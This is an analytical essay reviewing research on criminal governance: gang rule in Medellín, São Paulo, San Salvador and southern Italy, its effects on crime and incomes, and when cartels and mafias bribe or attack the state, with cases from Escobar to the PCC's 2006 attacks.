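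Popularity may also help a gang keep rivals out, since residents who dislike their gang might help another one take over. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* cites research on a similar case in Medellín in the 1980s, where residents turned against local gangs for failing to punish sexual violence, and disciplined guerrillas replaced the gangs. That is only one case, though, and in Rio, Barnes found that the threat of a rival made gangs harsher.

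Status and a sense of duty are harder to test. Some *combo* leaders grew up on the streets they control and said they were proud of looking after them. They may well mean it, but they would have reason to say so even if they didn't. A rich trafficker may also have high status whether or not he governs. One senior Medellín mafioso gave Lessing's research team a more practical reason for governing. He judged the *combo* leaders below him by the condition of their streets, because "you can always see if the neighborhood is organized or not."

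### Twenty months of extra city services

The boundary study measured the combined effects of police and city offices over three decades. An experiment in Medellín tested what city services could do without more police. For *State-Building in the City* (2026), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped the mayor's office choose 80 small areas, each with 1,000 to 3,000 residents and a local *combo*. They picked 40 at random for extra attention from April 2018 to December 2019.

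Each of the 40 areas got a full-time city worker, who helped residents with disputes and passed their complaints to the right office. Normally one such worker covers a whole district. The city also held street festivals and extra meetings with officials, and set up a task force for problems such as broken playgrounds and uncollected rubbish. The researchers estimate that these areas received at least ten times the usual attention from city staff.

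On average, the intervention achieved almost nothing. Residents barely noticed the difference, and their trust in the state didn't rise. The researchers had originally expected the *combos* to govern less, but they governed about as much as before. Two-thirds of the city workers reported no interference from the gang, and most of the rest said its members only watched. Gang members said in interviews that they worried about police but not city staff. That fits the idea that gangs govern to protect drug sales, since social workers don't raid drug corners. But 20 months may also have been too short for a gang to react.

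The average combines two different results. In the half of the areas where the state had been stronger to begin with, its standing with residents rose by about 10 per cent, reported crime fell by 40 per cent, and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 45 per cent. In the other half, where gangs had been relatively stronger, nothing improved. City workers there reported twice as often as those in the first half that the city had broken its promises. One worker gathered more than 60 people for a meeting with officials that no official attended.

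The researchers had expected the opposite, with the largest gains where the state had been weakest. Their finding comes from about 40 areas in each half, and it didn't hold when they sorted the areas by how visible police and city staff had been. If the finding is right, the vacuum explanation is partly correct about where the state is weak, but wrong about how easily a government can fill the gap.

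### Order without an agreement

A government may also have little reason to remove a gang that keeps a district quiet. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* uses the term symbiosis for cases where a state and a criminal organisation benefit each other, which they can do without an agreement, bribe or shared aim. Lessing borrows the idea from biology, where one creature's waste may be another's food.

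The order that a gang keeps in prison for its own members' safety lets a government run overcrowded prisons with few guards, bad food and poor medical care, without constant riots. The government can then imprison more people, which strengthens the gang further. No official has to meet a gang leader for this to happen, and the two sides may even be fighting each other, as in São Paulo. Similarly, when a gang bans theft in a poor district to keep the police away, the government faces fewer complaints and can more easily put off spending money there.

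Bribery is different because officials knowingly sell their tolerance, as they long did in Mexico. Lessing argues that governing gives a gang little to share with a corrupt policeman, since settling a quarrel between neighbours is neither a crime nor very profitable. In an alliance, the state relies on a criminal group's force against a common enemy, as when Sicilian mafiosi helped the army put down the peasant leagues. Infiltration goes further because criminals get inside the state and use its powers for their own ends, as mafias have done in Italian town councils.

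Real cases can mix these. In Medellín, patrol officers take small payments to leave a *combo* alone, but relations between the gangs and higher-ranking police are hostile. In the 18-country survey, people living where a gang governs were less likely to call their police corrupt than people living where a gang is present but doesn't govern. That suggests bribery isn't the usual basis of criminal rule, though residents may not know what bribes their police take.

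It is much harder to show that a gang's order causes a government's neglect. The Medellín experiment suggests that a government may neglect a district because the state is weak there, whether or not its gang keeps order. If services produce results only where the state is already strong, a mayor who wants results before the next election will spend the money in those places. The researchers call this a "neglect trap". Neither Lessing nor the Medellín researchers have measured how much a government would have spent on the same district if its gang had kept no order, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

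## Are people better or worse off under criminal rule?

The order a gang imposes may suit a government that would rather not spend money on a district, but its effect on residents depends heavily on what they would have had otherwise. In São Paulo, the PCC's arrival seems to have made some poor districts a little safer and busier. In San Salvador and southern Italy, researchers have found large income losses where criminal groups established themselves.

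### Who made São Paulo safer?

The city of São Paulo recorded 5,979 violent deaths in 2000 and 1,311 in 2007, a fall of 78 per cent. The state government credits its own policies. Several ethnographers who worked in the city's outskirts credit the PCC's ban on unauthorised killings. Three statistical studies of the question appear to contradict one another.

Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, looked for the PCC's effect in individual favelas. They dated its arrival from the first mentions of the gang in calls to an anonymous crime hotline, and found 510 favelas that it had entered between February 2005 and September 2009. The PCC tended to enter the more violent favelas first, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They instead compared each favela's monthly police reports before and after the gang arrived, allowing for the general fall in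 crime and the faster fall in places that had started out more violent.

By this measure, the PCC's arrival reduced reported violent crime by 11 per cent. The average favela in the sample had about 11 such crimes a year, mostly assaults, so this meant little more than one fewer a year. Murders fell by an estimated 16 per cent, but they were so rare in any one favela that the true effect could have been zero. Theft and robbery did not change. Almost all of the effect came from the more violent half of the favelas. The researchers suggest that the PCC was suppressing violence that hurt its drug business rather than crime in general.

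The arrival dates are rough. The PCC attacked police across the state in May 2006, and within two months the share of these favelas with a recorded mention of the gang jumped from 46 to 74 per cent. Some callers had probably just learned its name from the news.

*O "Mistério de São Paulo" e o Papel do PCC na Redução* (Justus, Kahn and Cerqueira, 2016) compared whole municipalities instead. It used the number of attacks in May 2006 to estimate the PCC's local strength, because the PCC's leaders had ordered every member outside prison to take part. There were 287 attacks in 109 municipalities. If the PCC had brought murder down, places with more attacks per resident should have seen larger falls between 2002–05 and 2007–10. The study found no statistically significant link across 644 municipalities. Murder fell faster where the authorities had restricted alcohol sales, created a municipal guard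 or introduced Infocrim, a crime-mapping system that helps police commanders decide where to send officers.

They also list facts that fit the PCC explanation badly. Murders began to fall in 1999, years before the gang showed its strength on the streets, and they fell in about 500 of the state's 645 municipalities. Car theft, killings during robberies and murders of people unlike typical gang members also fell. Many killings happened late at night on weekends among people who had been drinking, and a gang leader in prison can do little to prevent those.

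However, their measure of the PCC has serious problems, some of which they acknowledge. It treats the PCC as absent everywhere before 2006. If the gang had already reduced murders in a town by 2003, murders there would fall less afterwards, and the PCC would seem to have had no effect. The police also cracked down hardest where the attacks took place. *Peace Dividends* (Pantaleão, 2025) adds that the PCC chose its targets strategically, so a town without attacks may have had a strong branch.

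Freire, in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, asked what would have happened to the whole state without the policies it introduced from 1999, which included stricter gun control, more imprisonment and better police intelligence. No other state is a close enough match, so Freire built a "synthetic" São Paulo out of several, weighted so that together they resembled the real one before 1999:

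synthetic São Paulo ≈ 0.27 × Santa Catarina + 0.21 × Federal District + 0.21 × Espírito Santo + 0.17 × Rio de Janeiro + 0.14 × Roraima

The two murder rates stayed close until 1998 and then separated. By 2009 the real state had 15 murders per 100,000 people and the synthetic one had 32. Freire estimates that the policies saved about 20,000 lives over the period.

That estimate of 20,000 lives saved includes any that the PCC saved. Freire argues that the gang grew because the state was imprisoning so many people, and treats anything the gang did to reduce murder as an indirect result of state policy. Freire doubts that the PCC saved many lives, but the method can't separate them from the rest.

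The three results can be reconciled. The favela study measures only what changed when the PCC reached a particular place, so it would barely detect the effect of an order that calmed the whole city at once. A modest effect in some favelas could easily be too small to detect in the averages for whole municipalities. Freire's comparison would count both effects as successes of state policy.

The favela study, which has the most detailed data of the three, doesn't support the claim that the PCC was the main cause. Its 510 favelas accounted for about 12 per cent of the city's violent crime, so an 11 per cent reduction there lowers the city's total by only about 1.3 per cent. This estimate leaves out any effect the PCC had in poor districts that aren't favelas, or before 2005, when it was already present in more than a third of the favelas. Pantaleão points out that the gang spread mainly between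 2003 and 2006, and that murders fell fastest in the favelas. But murders had already been falling for about four years by 2003. The PCC probably helped, but most of the decline seems to have had other causes.

### Could the missing murders be hidden?

A gang that wants to keep the police away has a reason to hide its victims' bodies as well as to kill fewer people. If nobody finds the body, the victim may be listed as missing, and the murder rate falls without anyone being safer. Officials can also undercount murders by recording the cause of a violent death as "undetermined". Freire cites an estimate that Brazil had 18.3 per cent more murders between 1996 and 2010 than the official figures showed, largely for this reason. Freire uses death records rather than police files to avoid the problem, but death records can themselves list a cause as "undetermined", so this may not solve it.

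Hidden killings are very unlikely to explain the citywide fall in recorded killings. Raising the 2007 figure by 18.3 per cent gives about 1,550 deaths, which is still 74 per cent below the uncorrected figure for 2000. To account for the entire fall, killers would have had to conceal more than 4,600 extra deaths a year by 2007.

Hidden bodies could more easily account for the PCC's apparent effect on murder. The 510 favelas had roughly 165 recorded murders in 2005, so a 16 per cent fall means about 26 fewer a year. If the PCC's arrival led killers to hide 26 more bodies a year across all those favelas, the actual number of murders would not have fallen. None of the three studies uses missing-person records, which might show whether this happened.

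The fall in violent crime is harder to explain away, because it amounts to about 600 fewer reports a year, far more than all the murders in these favelas. Most of those crimes were assaults, whose victims survived. Some victims may have gone to the PCC's courts instead of the police. But in surveys, the share of assault victims in favelas who said they had gone to the police rose from 38 per cent in 2003 to 54 per cent in 2008. This is evidence against such a shift, but it isn't conclusive, because the surveys don't distinguish favelas under the PCC from the rest.

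### Jobs and shops under the PCC

If the PCC made some districts safer, more people should have been willing to open shops there. Pantaleão tested this by comparing areas that the PCC had entered with similar ones that it reached later. The study used the same hotline data, along with official records of jobs and firms for 206 areas of the city that contain favelas.

After the PCC arrived, an area had on average 15.5 per cent more formal jobs and 23.7 per cent more formal businesses than it would otherwise have had. That comes to about 1,570 jobs and 67 businesses per area, though the true number of jobs could be anywhere from about 860 to 3,000. Nearly all the growth was in shops and other commerce, with a little in services and none in industry. A police investigator told Pantaleão that the man who installs the internet is no longer afraid to come in: "There may not be a police patrol,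 but there is another security."

Some of these businesses may have already existed and only then registered. Pantaleão also used night-time satellite images of 823 favelas to capture trade that never appears in official records, since busier places tend to give off more light. Brightness rose by about 4 per cent after the PCC arrived. This is the weakest of the results, because one newer statistical method doesn't reproduce it and many favelas were already close to the brightest level the satellite could record.

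The evidence on jobs is stronger, since areas the PCC entered early had not been growing faster beforehand. But the study relies on the same uncertain arrival dates as the work on crime. It also counts an area as under the PCC as soon as the gang appears in any of its favelas, so some new shops may have opened on streets the gang did not govern.

Evidence from Rio de Janeiro suggests that removing a gang can hurt the local economy. From 2008, the state government sent police to take over favelas that criminal groups had dominated. *From Drug Lords to Police State* (Gentil-Fernandes, Guedes-Neto and Incio, 2022) used satellite measurements of light to compare these favelas with others, and found that economic activity fell after the takeover. Biderman and his co-authors cite research which found that the programme reduced crime. Residents may have become safer but poorer, perhaps because the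 drug trade had been bringing money in.

### Fifty metres apart in San Salvador

The gangs of El Salvador's capital left the people they ruled much poorer. In 1996 the United States began deporting many more Salvadoran migrants with criminal records, including members of two rival Californian gangs, MS-13 and 18th Street. The gangs soon divided parts of San Salvador between them, often using main roads as borders. In most of the city, those borders barely moved until the government's mass arrests in 2022.

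Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi (2025), in *Gangs, labor mobility, and development*, compared people living just inside gang territory with people about 50 metres away on the other side of the border. Households inside had 350 dollars a month less income, where the average was 625 dollars. They also had worse housing, and the school dropout rate was 2 percentage points higher. The 1992 census, taken before the gangs arrived, shows no such differences between the two sides. The economists calculate that people moving across the border could explain at most 14 per cent of the income gap.

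Extortion and violence don't explain it either, because gang members raided the neighbouring streets so regularly that people on both sides were equally exposed. Schools and hospitals were also about equally good on both sides, since the gangs let the government run them.

The difference was that people in gang territory could not leave it freely. The gangs set up checkpoints to keep out police informers and rivals, and made people show identity cards, which list the holder's address. One resident explained why he never went to the area across the road: "If they see me in there, they might think I'm a spy." Mobile phone data show that people inside gang territory travelled as far as their neighbours outside, but mostly within that territory. They were 50 percentage points more likely to work there, and 12 points less likely to work for a firm with at least 100 employees. The largest and best-paying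 firms were in other parts of the city, where people living outside gang territory could commute.

The 350 dollars understates the cost of the gangs because it leaves out the damage from extortion, which people on both sides suffered. Across El Salvador, the places least exposed to gangs gained more new businesses after 1996, and household income grew faster there.

### When the mafia came to Apulia and Basilicata

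Sicily and Calabria have had mafias for so long that nobody can observe what their economies were like before. The neighbouring regions of Apulia and Basilicata had little organised crime until the 1970s, when mafiosi moved in from elsewhere, some to escape a mafia war and others to reach new smuggling markets. *The Economic Costs of Organized Crime* (Pinotti 2012) uses this late arrival to estimate what a mafia costs a region's economy, with the same method that Freire later applied to São Paulo. It compares Apulia and Basilicata with a synthetic region made up mainly of Abruzzo and Molise, two southern regions with little mafia activity.

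Until the mid-1970s, Apulia and Basilicata grew as fast as comparable regions. Over the next thirty years, their income per person fell 16 per cent behind that of the synthetic region. Their murder rate had been about the same as the synthetic region's, but rose above it by as much as 3 per 100,000, twice Italy's average murder rate. Electricity use fell even further behind than income, which suggests that business had not just moved off the books. Private firms invested less, and the public investment that replaced theirs was less productive. Pinotti tentatively suggests that mafias frightened private investors away while making money from public contracts, as they did on the Calabrian motorway.

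Becker and Klößner (2016), in *Estimating the Economic Costs of Organized Crime By Generalized Synthetic Control Methods*, repeated the analysis with different software. Their estimate of the loss was slightly smaller with Pinotti's own method and about the same with several others. They were less sure of its cause, because when they applied Pinotti's method to regions that no mafia had entered, the gap for Apulia and Basilicata no longer stood out from all the others. They also concluded that the mafia could not have caused the whole drop in electricity use. The 16 per cent is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it is quite uncertain.

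### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the criminal groups and from what each study compares them with.

| Study | Who ruled, and their main income | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | The PCC; drugs | The same favelas before the PCC arrived | 11% less violent crime |
| Pantaleão | The PCC; drugs | Similar areas that the PCC reached later | 15.5% more formal jobs |
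| Melnikov and colleagues | Two rival gangs; extortion | Streets 50 metres away, outside gang territory | 350 dollars a month less per household |
| Pinotti | Mafias; smuggling, extortion and public contracts | Regions with little organised crime | 16% less income per person |

The São Paulo studies compare the PCC with what came before it, when small gangs fought over drug corners and the police often took sides for bribes. The other two compare criminal rule with ordinary life under a state. Suppose a family would earn 500 dollars a month amid gang wars, 550 under one stable gang and 700 under a government that kept order. A São Paulo-style study would correctly find that the gang made the family 50 dollars a month better off, and a San Salvador-style study would correctly find that it made them 150 dollars worse off.

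How people fare also depends on whether the group has rivals. In 1973 the economist James Buchanan argued that monopoly, which is usually bad for customers, might be good for everyone else when the product is crime, because a monopolist sells less and avoids violence that attracts the police. Biderman and his co-authors think the PCC has another reason to keep the peace because it is the main wholesaler. It supplies more when dealers compete by cutting prices, but loses sales when they shoot at each other, because customers stay away.

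A monopoly keeps the peace only if it is hard to challenge. A rival who captures a favela in Rio gains its whole drug trade, so an attack can be worth the risk. In São Paulo, a challenger would first have to defeat the PCC inside the prisons, where state guards protect it from outside attack. The PCC therefore does not need barricades on most streets, and residents can travel to work. Each Salvadoran gang also had a monopoly in its own territory, but its enemy was across the road, so it confined residents to protect itself.

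The source of a gang's money also affects how residents fare, though perhaps less than one might expect. Pantaleão stresses that the PCC earns its money mainly from drugs and forbids the extortion of local shops, so shopkeepers keep what they earn. Salvadoran gangs were poor and relied on extortion. They restricted residents' movement, although by Olson's reasoning about stationary bandits they should have wanted the people they taxed to find better jobs. But they also collected from businesses all over the city, and they evidently feared an attack aided by informers, whom free movement might have let in, more than they valued the extra income.

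São Paulo's results are therefore a poor guide to how most gangs affect the people they rule. Pantaleão calls the conditions that produced them rare and fragile, and warns governments not to treat those results as a reason to tolerate criminal control.

### What murder rates and incomes leave out

Many poor Brazilians can't count on fair treatment from the state, so some may prefer the PCC's hearings. But a resident whom the PCC wrongly punishes can't appeal to an independent judge or vote its leaders out.

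Punishments can be brutal, and unreported beatings don't appear in crime figures. Biderman and his co-authors note that the PCC's usual punishment for theft is banishment, which can make a person lose his home and his job. A banished man's income no longer counts toward the favela's average, so the favela may appear better off after he leaves. The PCC files that Lessing and Denyer Willis studied mainly concern drug dealers and contain little about how the gang treats other residents. In San Salvador, the gangs tracked down people who had fled their territory and killed many of them.

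Criminal rule also limits people's political freedom, even when it makes them safer and richer. The Salvadoran gangs decided which parties could campaign in their neighbourhoods and threatened violence to influence how residents voted. Acemoglu and his co-authors found that elections in Sicily became less competitive where the mafia was strong.

The peace can end without residents having any say. In May 2006 the PCC launched a wave of attacks, apparently because the state was moving its leaders to a stricter prison. The attacks and the police reprisals that followed left more than 150 people dead. If the PCC's arrival prevented about 26 murders a year in the 510 favelas, it would take almost six years to prevent as many deaths there as that one conflict caused. The comparison is rough, because the PCC may have prevented murders elsewhere too. The PCC and the police fought again in 2012, and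 in 2016 the gang went to war with the Comando Vermelho.

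## When do criminal groups avoid the state, bribe it or attack it?

In most years the PCC avoids the police or bribes them, as nearly all criminal organisations do. Attacking a state is dangerous because the state almost always has more men and guns. Yet a few groups have murdered ministers and judges, or killed dozens of police officers in a week. Lessing, who studied the drug wars of Colombia, Mexico and Brazil, gives the fullest explanation of when groups attack the state, starting with the purpose of the violence.

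### Changing the state or replacing it

A rebel army fights to take something the government holds, such as the capital or a province. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing, 2013) argues that cartels fight states for a narrower purpose, which is to coerce officials and influence policy. A trafficker who bombs a courthouse may want judges to stop extraditing his partners, but he doesn't want to run the courts. Such a war has no obvious end, because the state will still have the power to arrest him. An explanation therefore has to show why he keeps using violence when he could hide or pay bribes.

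Others think cartels have become a new kind of rebel. In *From Drug Wars to Criminal Insurgency*, Sullivan (2012) argues that Mexican cartels are waging a "criminal insurgency" against the existing system of states and becoming political as well as economic powers. Small Wars Journal's *El Centro Annotated Subject Bibliography* (2026) lists the four stages he proposed, in order of severity. Gangs first dominate the life of a district. They then fight over this "parallel state", and the violence spreads to the public and the police. Next they attack the state to protect their freedom to operate. In the last stage, the state can no longer respond.

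Lessing replies that this approach obscures the difference between what rebels want and what cartels want. But the bibliography describes criminal insurgents as "impunity-seeking actors" who want to get rich without state interference, which is close to Lessing's own view. It adds that such a group becomes political anyway once it has enough money and guns to control a region, and Rio's barricaded favelas are some evidence for this. It also lists a dissenting study by Esteban Arratia Sandoval, who concludes that organised crime in Mexico has not replaced its profit motive with a political one.

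The choice of label affects policy. A government that believes it faces an insurgency has reason to try to destroy the group. If the group is fighting only to change how the state treats it, the government may be able to end the fighting by changing what the group gains from violence. Brazil's justice ministry has promoted lectures on criminal insurgency, so the insurgency view is reaching people who plan operations there.

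### Silver or lead

A group can respond to the police in three ways, and most groups mix them. It can hide, which reduces arrests but slows business, as Provenzano's hand-carried notes did. It can bribe officers, which makes them accomplices but costs money. Or it can fight, which makes enforcing the law dangerous. Lessing (2012), in *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, observes that fighting usually brings more repression, which is why groups often prefer to hide.

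Criminal groups fight the state for two main reasons. The more common is to get a better deal from corrupt officials. Colombians call the offer *plata o plomo*, "silver or lead", meaning take the bribe or take a bullet. Suppose a trafficker would pay up to $100,000 to avoid arrest, and he and the arresting officer settle on a bribe of $50,000. If he also threatens the officer's family, the officer may accept $25,000, so the threat saves him $25,000. Now suppose the government doubles prison sentences, and the trafficker would pay up to $200,000 to avoid arrest. The officer can ask for $100,000, and a threat that halves the bribe saves $50,000. Where many officers are corrupt, a crackdown can therefore make intimidation more valuable.

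Criminal groups also use violence to press a government to change a law or policy. This violence has to be public, because voters and ministers must feel it, whereas a threat to one officer works best in private. It is also rarer, partly because if one cartel wins a softer law by bombing, its competitors benefit too without having risked anything.

### When does violence pay?

Conditional repression is a policy of striking criminal groups much harder when they use violence than when they do not. Suppose that violence saves a group 10 in bribes and arrests. Let *Q* be the losses the state inflicts on a quiet group and *V* the losses it inflicts on a violent one. Violence pays when

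10 > *V* − *Q*

| Policy | Cost of staying quiet | Cost of violence, after the saving of 10 | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of 40 for everyone | 40 | 30 | attacks |
| Losses of 80 for everyone | 80 | 70 | attacks |
| 36 if quiet, 44 if violent | 36 | 34 | attacks |
| 20 if quiet, 60 if violent | 20 | 50 | hides |

Doubling the losses in the second row does not deter violence, because a group that stays quiet loses just as much as a violent one. In the third row the state treats violent groups worse, but the difference of 8 is less than the 10 that a group saves by using violence. In the last row the state deters violence because the difference is 40, half of which comes from leniency towards quiet groups.

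Lessing developed the idea to explain why similar crackdowns had such different results. He found that over about six years, fighting between cartels and the state rose ninefold in Mexico and fell by two-thirds in Brazil. The Brazilian case is the police takeover of Rio's favelas that began in 2008. Lessing told InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers Latin America, that officials announced each occupation in advance, which gave gang members the chance to flee or put away their guns. Once inside, the police cared less about drug sales than about keeping violence down. This approach worked until the government extended the programme to more favelas than it had enough officers to cover, and violence returned.

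### Escobar's war and Cali's money

Pablo Escobar feared extradition above all. Under a 1979 treaty, Colombia could send traffickers to the United States, where he had little hope of bribing the judge or frightening the jury. He and his allies called themselves "the Extraditables" and said they preferred a grave in Colombia to a prison cell in the United States. In April 1984 his gunmen killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla. President Belisario Betancur, who had opposed extraditing Colombians, then began extraditing them.

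The war was at its worst in 1989. In August, gunmen killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become the next president and a supporter of extradition. The government then brought extradition back by emergency decree. In November, a bomb destroyed an airliner and killed all 107 people on board. In December, a truck bomb outside the security service's headquarters killed dozens more.

Lessing argues that the Colombian crackdown was unconditional, as in the first two rows of the table, and so pushed Escobar's Medellín cartel towards violence. César Gaviria, who became president in 1990, offered shorter sentences and protection from extradition to traffickers who surrendered and confessed. Three of Escobar's partners, the Ochoa brothers, gave themselves up within months. Escobar held out for better terms, using kidnapped journalists and relatives of politicians as leverage. Two of the hostages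 died. He surrendered on 19 June 1991, the day that an assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban extradition.

In Lessing's reading, Gaviria offered to forgive past violence if it stopped, and the offer contained Escobar until he escaped from prison in July 1992. A less flattering reading is that Escobar bombed and kidnapped until he got the law he wanted. Both can be true, and the second points to a real drawback of the policy, since the next trafficker may conclude that war brings concessions. Escobar had also helped to design the prison, and he kept running his business there. He ordered the murder of associates inside the prison, and escaped when the government then tried to move him. Police killed him in December 1993.

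The Cali cartel, led by the brothers Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, faced the same extradition law, but it bribed police officers and politicians and hardly ever attacked the government. It also helped to finance a vigilante group that hunted Escobar's associates. The formula alone can't explain why two groups under the same law behaved so differently. One likely reason is that the Cali leaders stood to gain from a ban on extradition whether or not they fought for it. Another is that the state didn't enforce the law equally. By 1989 it was concentrating on Escobar, so a trafficker who stayed quiet had much less to fear than one who planted bombs.

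Cali showed restraint towards the state but readily killed its own rivals. It still harmed the state, putting about 6 million dollars into the 1994 campaign of Ernesto Samper, who won the presidency. Under heavy American pressure, the police captured both brothers in 1995, and Cali did not respond with a war like Escobar's. Extradition was still banned, so the brothers could expect to serve their time in Colombia. The country restored extradition in 1997 and eventually sent both of them to the United States. A former American drug-enforcement official told Lessing that Colombia's later approach was "mowing the lawn", meaning that it went after whichever traffickers were most prominent and troublesome.

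### Cosa Nostra's bombs

Cosa Nostra had long preferred to have friends in government. After hundreds of mafiosi were convicted in a mass trial in Palermo, in a case built by the judge Giovanni Falcone and his colleagues, the bosses counted on their political contacts to get the verdicts overturned. Italy's highest court upheld the convictions in January 1992, and the arrangement broke down. In March, gunmen killed Salvo Lima, a Christian Democrat politician widely regarded as the mafia's link to Rome. In May, a bomb under a motorway killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. In July, a car bomb killed his fellow judge Paolo Borsellino and five more bodyguards.

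The government responded with far more force than it had used before. It sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, held mafia prisoners in strict isolation and offered protection to members who testified. In January 1993 police caught Salvatore Riina, the boss behind the campaign. His allies then bombed Florence, Milan and Rome, killing ten people and damaging churches and an art gallery. The bosses wanted these attacks to make the government end the isolation regime and weaken its rules on informers.

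People still dispute whether the mafia gained anything from the bombings. In November 1993 the justice minister let the isolation orders lapse for more than 300 prisoners, which some prosecutors saw as a concession. The minister denied any deal, and in 2023 Italy's highest court acquitted the former police officers accused of helping to carry the mafia's threats to the government. Most of the evidence suggests that the bombings failed and left the mafia worse off. Hundreds of mafiosi became informers, and by mid-1996 police had caught the main organisers of the bombings.

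Provenzano, who had been Riina's partner, then chose to stay out of sight. As part of this policy, he lowered protection fees and communicated by typed notes, as described earlier, and generally avoided murders that would make the news. His choice fits the last row of the table only in part. The state had plainly made violence riskier for the Mafia, but it never promised to spare quiet mafiosi. It made the isolation regime permanent in 2002 and went on arresting people. Staying quiet did draw less attention to Provenzano, because politicians and journalists had other things to worry about, and he stayed free until 2006. A state can therefore end up with something close to conditional repression without adopting it as a policy, because it concentrates its effort on murders.

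### São Paulo, May 2006

The PCC began its attacks on 12 May 2006 in retaliation for the transfer of its jailed leaders to maximum-security prisons, Hennigan reported that year in *Executed in retaliation for gang violence*. A five-year investigation by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and the Brazilian group Justiça Global found that police corruption was another cause. Over the previous year, officers had used wiretaps on gang leaders' families and kidnapped some of their relatives to extract bribes. If that is right, the PCC was using violence in both of Lessing's senses, against a prison policy and against the bribes police demanded to leave it alone.

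Prisoners rebelled in 74 detention centres while PCC members outside shot at police officers, their homes and police stations. Fantin (2026) reports in *Alckmin teria subestimado PCC antes de ataques em São Paulo* that the state government had earlier declared the PCC finished and was taken by surprise. But the Harvard investigators found that senior officials had known of the threat and failed to warn their own police.

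Cano and Alvadia (2008) give the best count of the dead in *Análise dos impactos dos ataques do PCC em São Paulo*. They collected police reports and autopsies for the 564 gun deaths they could trace in the state over ten days.

| Date | Police and other officials killed | Others killed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | 33 | 51 |
| 14–17 May | 22 | 331 |
| 18–21 May | 0 | 43 |
| Date unknown | 4 | 80 |
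| **Total** | **59** | **505** |

Some of these people died in murders unrelated to the PCC. Based on earlier years, Cano and Alvadia expected 135 to 176 gun deaths in such a period, so they attribute about 400 to the attacks and the response. That is far above the commonly quoted total of about 150, which is close to the government's early count. If the PCC prevented 26 murders a year in the favelas that Biderman and his co-authors studied, it would need about 15 years to prevent as many deaths as the attacks and the response caused in those ten days.

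The dates suggest that most of the killing was reprisal. More than half of the officials died in the first two days, when the PCC was attacking. Most of the other victims died over the next four days, when few officials were being shot. On 16 May, 16 people died for every one wounded, a ratio more typical of executions than of gunfights. In the first days, the ratio was two to four. Hooded groups killed at least 53 people, and witnesses and officials suspected that some of their members were police. The Harvard investigators found signs of execution by police in 122 killings. The police homicide unit identified the killers in 12 of 14 cases where the victim was a state agent, but in only 4 of 34 where the suspects were police.

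This was repression on a huge scale, but it was hardly conditional, because most of it fell on young men in poor districts and not on the people who had ordered the attacks. It therefore doesn't explain well why the PCC stopped. Officials had visited Marcola in prison, and the worst of the violence ended soon afterwards, though nobody has established what, if anything, they agreed. The PCC attacked again that July and August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Brazil’s Powerful Prison Gang*. LatinNews' *Second São Paulo 'offensive' has different outcome* (2006) reports that the July wave caused far less bloodshed. This time the government restrained its police, relied more on intelligence and went after the gang's money.

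Over the next decade, the state and the PCC settled into the prison symbiosis described earlier, which Adorno and Dias (2016) call precarious and unstable in *Cronologia dos “Ataques de 2006” e a nova configuração de poder*. The PCC had shown what it could do if the state upset the arrangement, and that demonstration may have been worth more to it than any particular concession.

Courts are still hearing cases about those ten days. In August 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled that the crimes of May 2006 were a grave violation of human rights, so no time limit applies to them (Brasil de Fato, *Decisão de não prescrição dos crimes de maio coroa 20 anos*, 2026). Marcola and other PCC leaders are due to face a jury in May 2027 for attacks on military police (Mazzoco, *Por que Marcola e outros chefões do PCC irão a júri popular*, 2026).

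### Why governments rarely reward quiet

Few governments use conditional repression, even if it works, partly because a state is seldom a single actor. Lessing names divided security forces as a barrier, and São Paulo is an example of how they can undo a policy. A gang gains little from avoiding violence if the prison service leaves it alone but police officers kidnap its leaders' relatives for ransom.

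The state also has to punish the right group, which is harder when several are fighting each other. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) models cartels that compete for smuggling routes. For example, two cartels at peace could split profits of 100 a year equally. If one attacks without warning, it takes nearly all of the 100 that year, but afterwards both spend so much on fighting that each clears only 25 a year. A boss who values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's does better to keep the peace, which is worth 500 to him in the long run, against 325 for attacking. If he expects to be dead or in prison soon, he may value next year's money at only 50 per cent of this year's, and attacking becomes the better choice because it is worth 125, against 100 for peace.

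So a government that hunts every boss whenever violence rises can make the violence worse. Seizing drugs from every cartel can do the same, because users cut back only a little when prices rise. If the police seize a tenth of the supply and the price goes up by a fifth, the cartels' income rises by 8 per cent and they have more to fight over. Castillo and Kronick find that the state can reliably reduce violence only by singling out the cartel that broke the peace. Their model covers wars between cartels, not attacks on the state, but a government facing both has to satisfy both conditions.

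The policy's drawbacks also come first and its benefits much later, as the political scientist Martin Castillo-Quintana points out in JOP Blog's *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?* The Sinaloa trafficker Ismael Zambada evaded capture for more than 30 years. A president with a few years in office can't credibly threaten to pursue such a man until he is caught, so the threat may not deter him. Castillo-Quintana thinks the United States has made the policy harder to carry out by tying aid and trade to the capture and extradition of drug lords, whether or not they were violent.

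The most serious obstacle may be political. A policy that deters violence needs what Lessing calls "a bright line", which criminals can see before they cross it. But to draw that line in public, a minister has to say that the police will go easier on traffickers who don't shoot, and opponents will call that weakness or collusion. A government that has vowed to wipe out the drug trade can't say it. Some leaders may never face this dilemma because, as Lessing (2018) allows in *Making Peace in Drug Wars*, they may not realise that an unconditional crackdown can start a war, or may care more about other goals.

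Criminals can also misjudge the state. Riina apparently expected the Italian state to give way, but it came after him. The formula assumes that a boss knows roughly what *V* and *Q* are. In practice he has to guess them from what the state did to other people, and a boss who has gone unpunished for murder for years is likely to guess too low. This also makes the theory hard to test. Researchers can count bombs and arrests, but they can't observe the losses a boss expected when he made his choice. Inferring from a group's violence that the state left it little reason to stay quiet would assume the theory is true. Better evidence comes from policy changes with known dates, such as Gaviria's 1990 offer and the occupations in Rio, but there are few of these.

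## Why did Mexico's arrangement between traffickers and officials break down?

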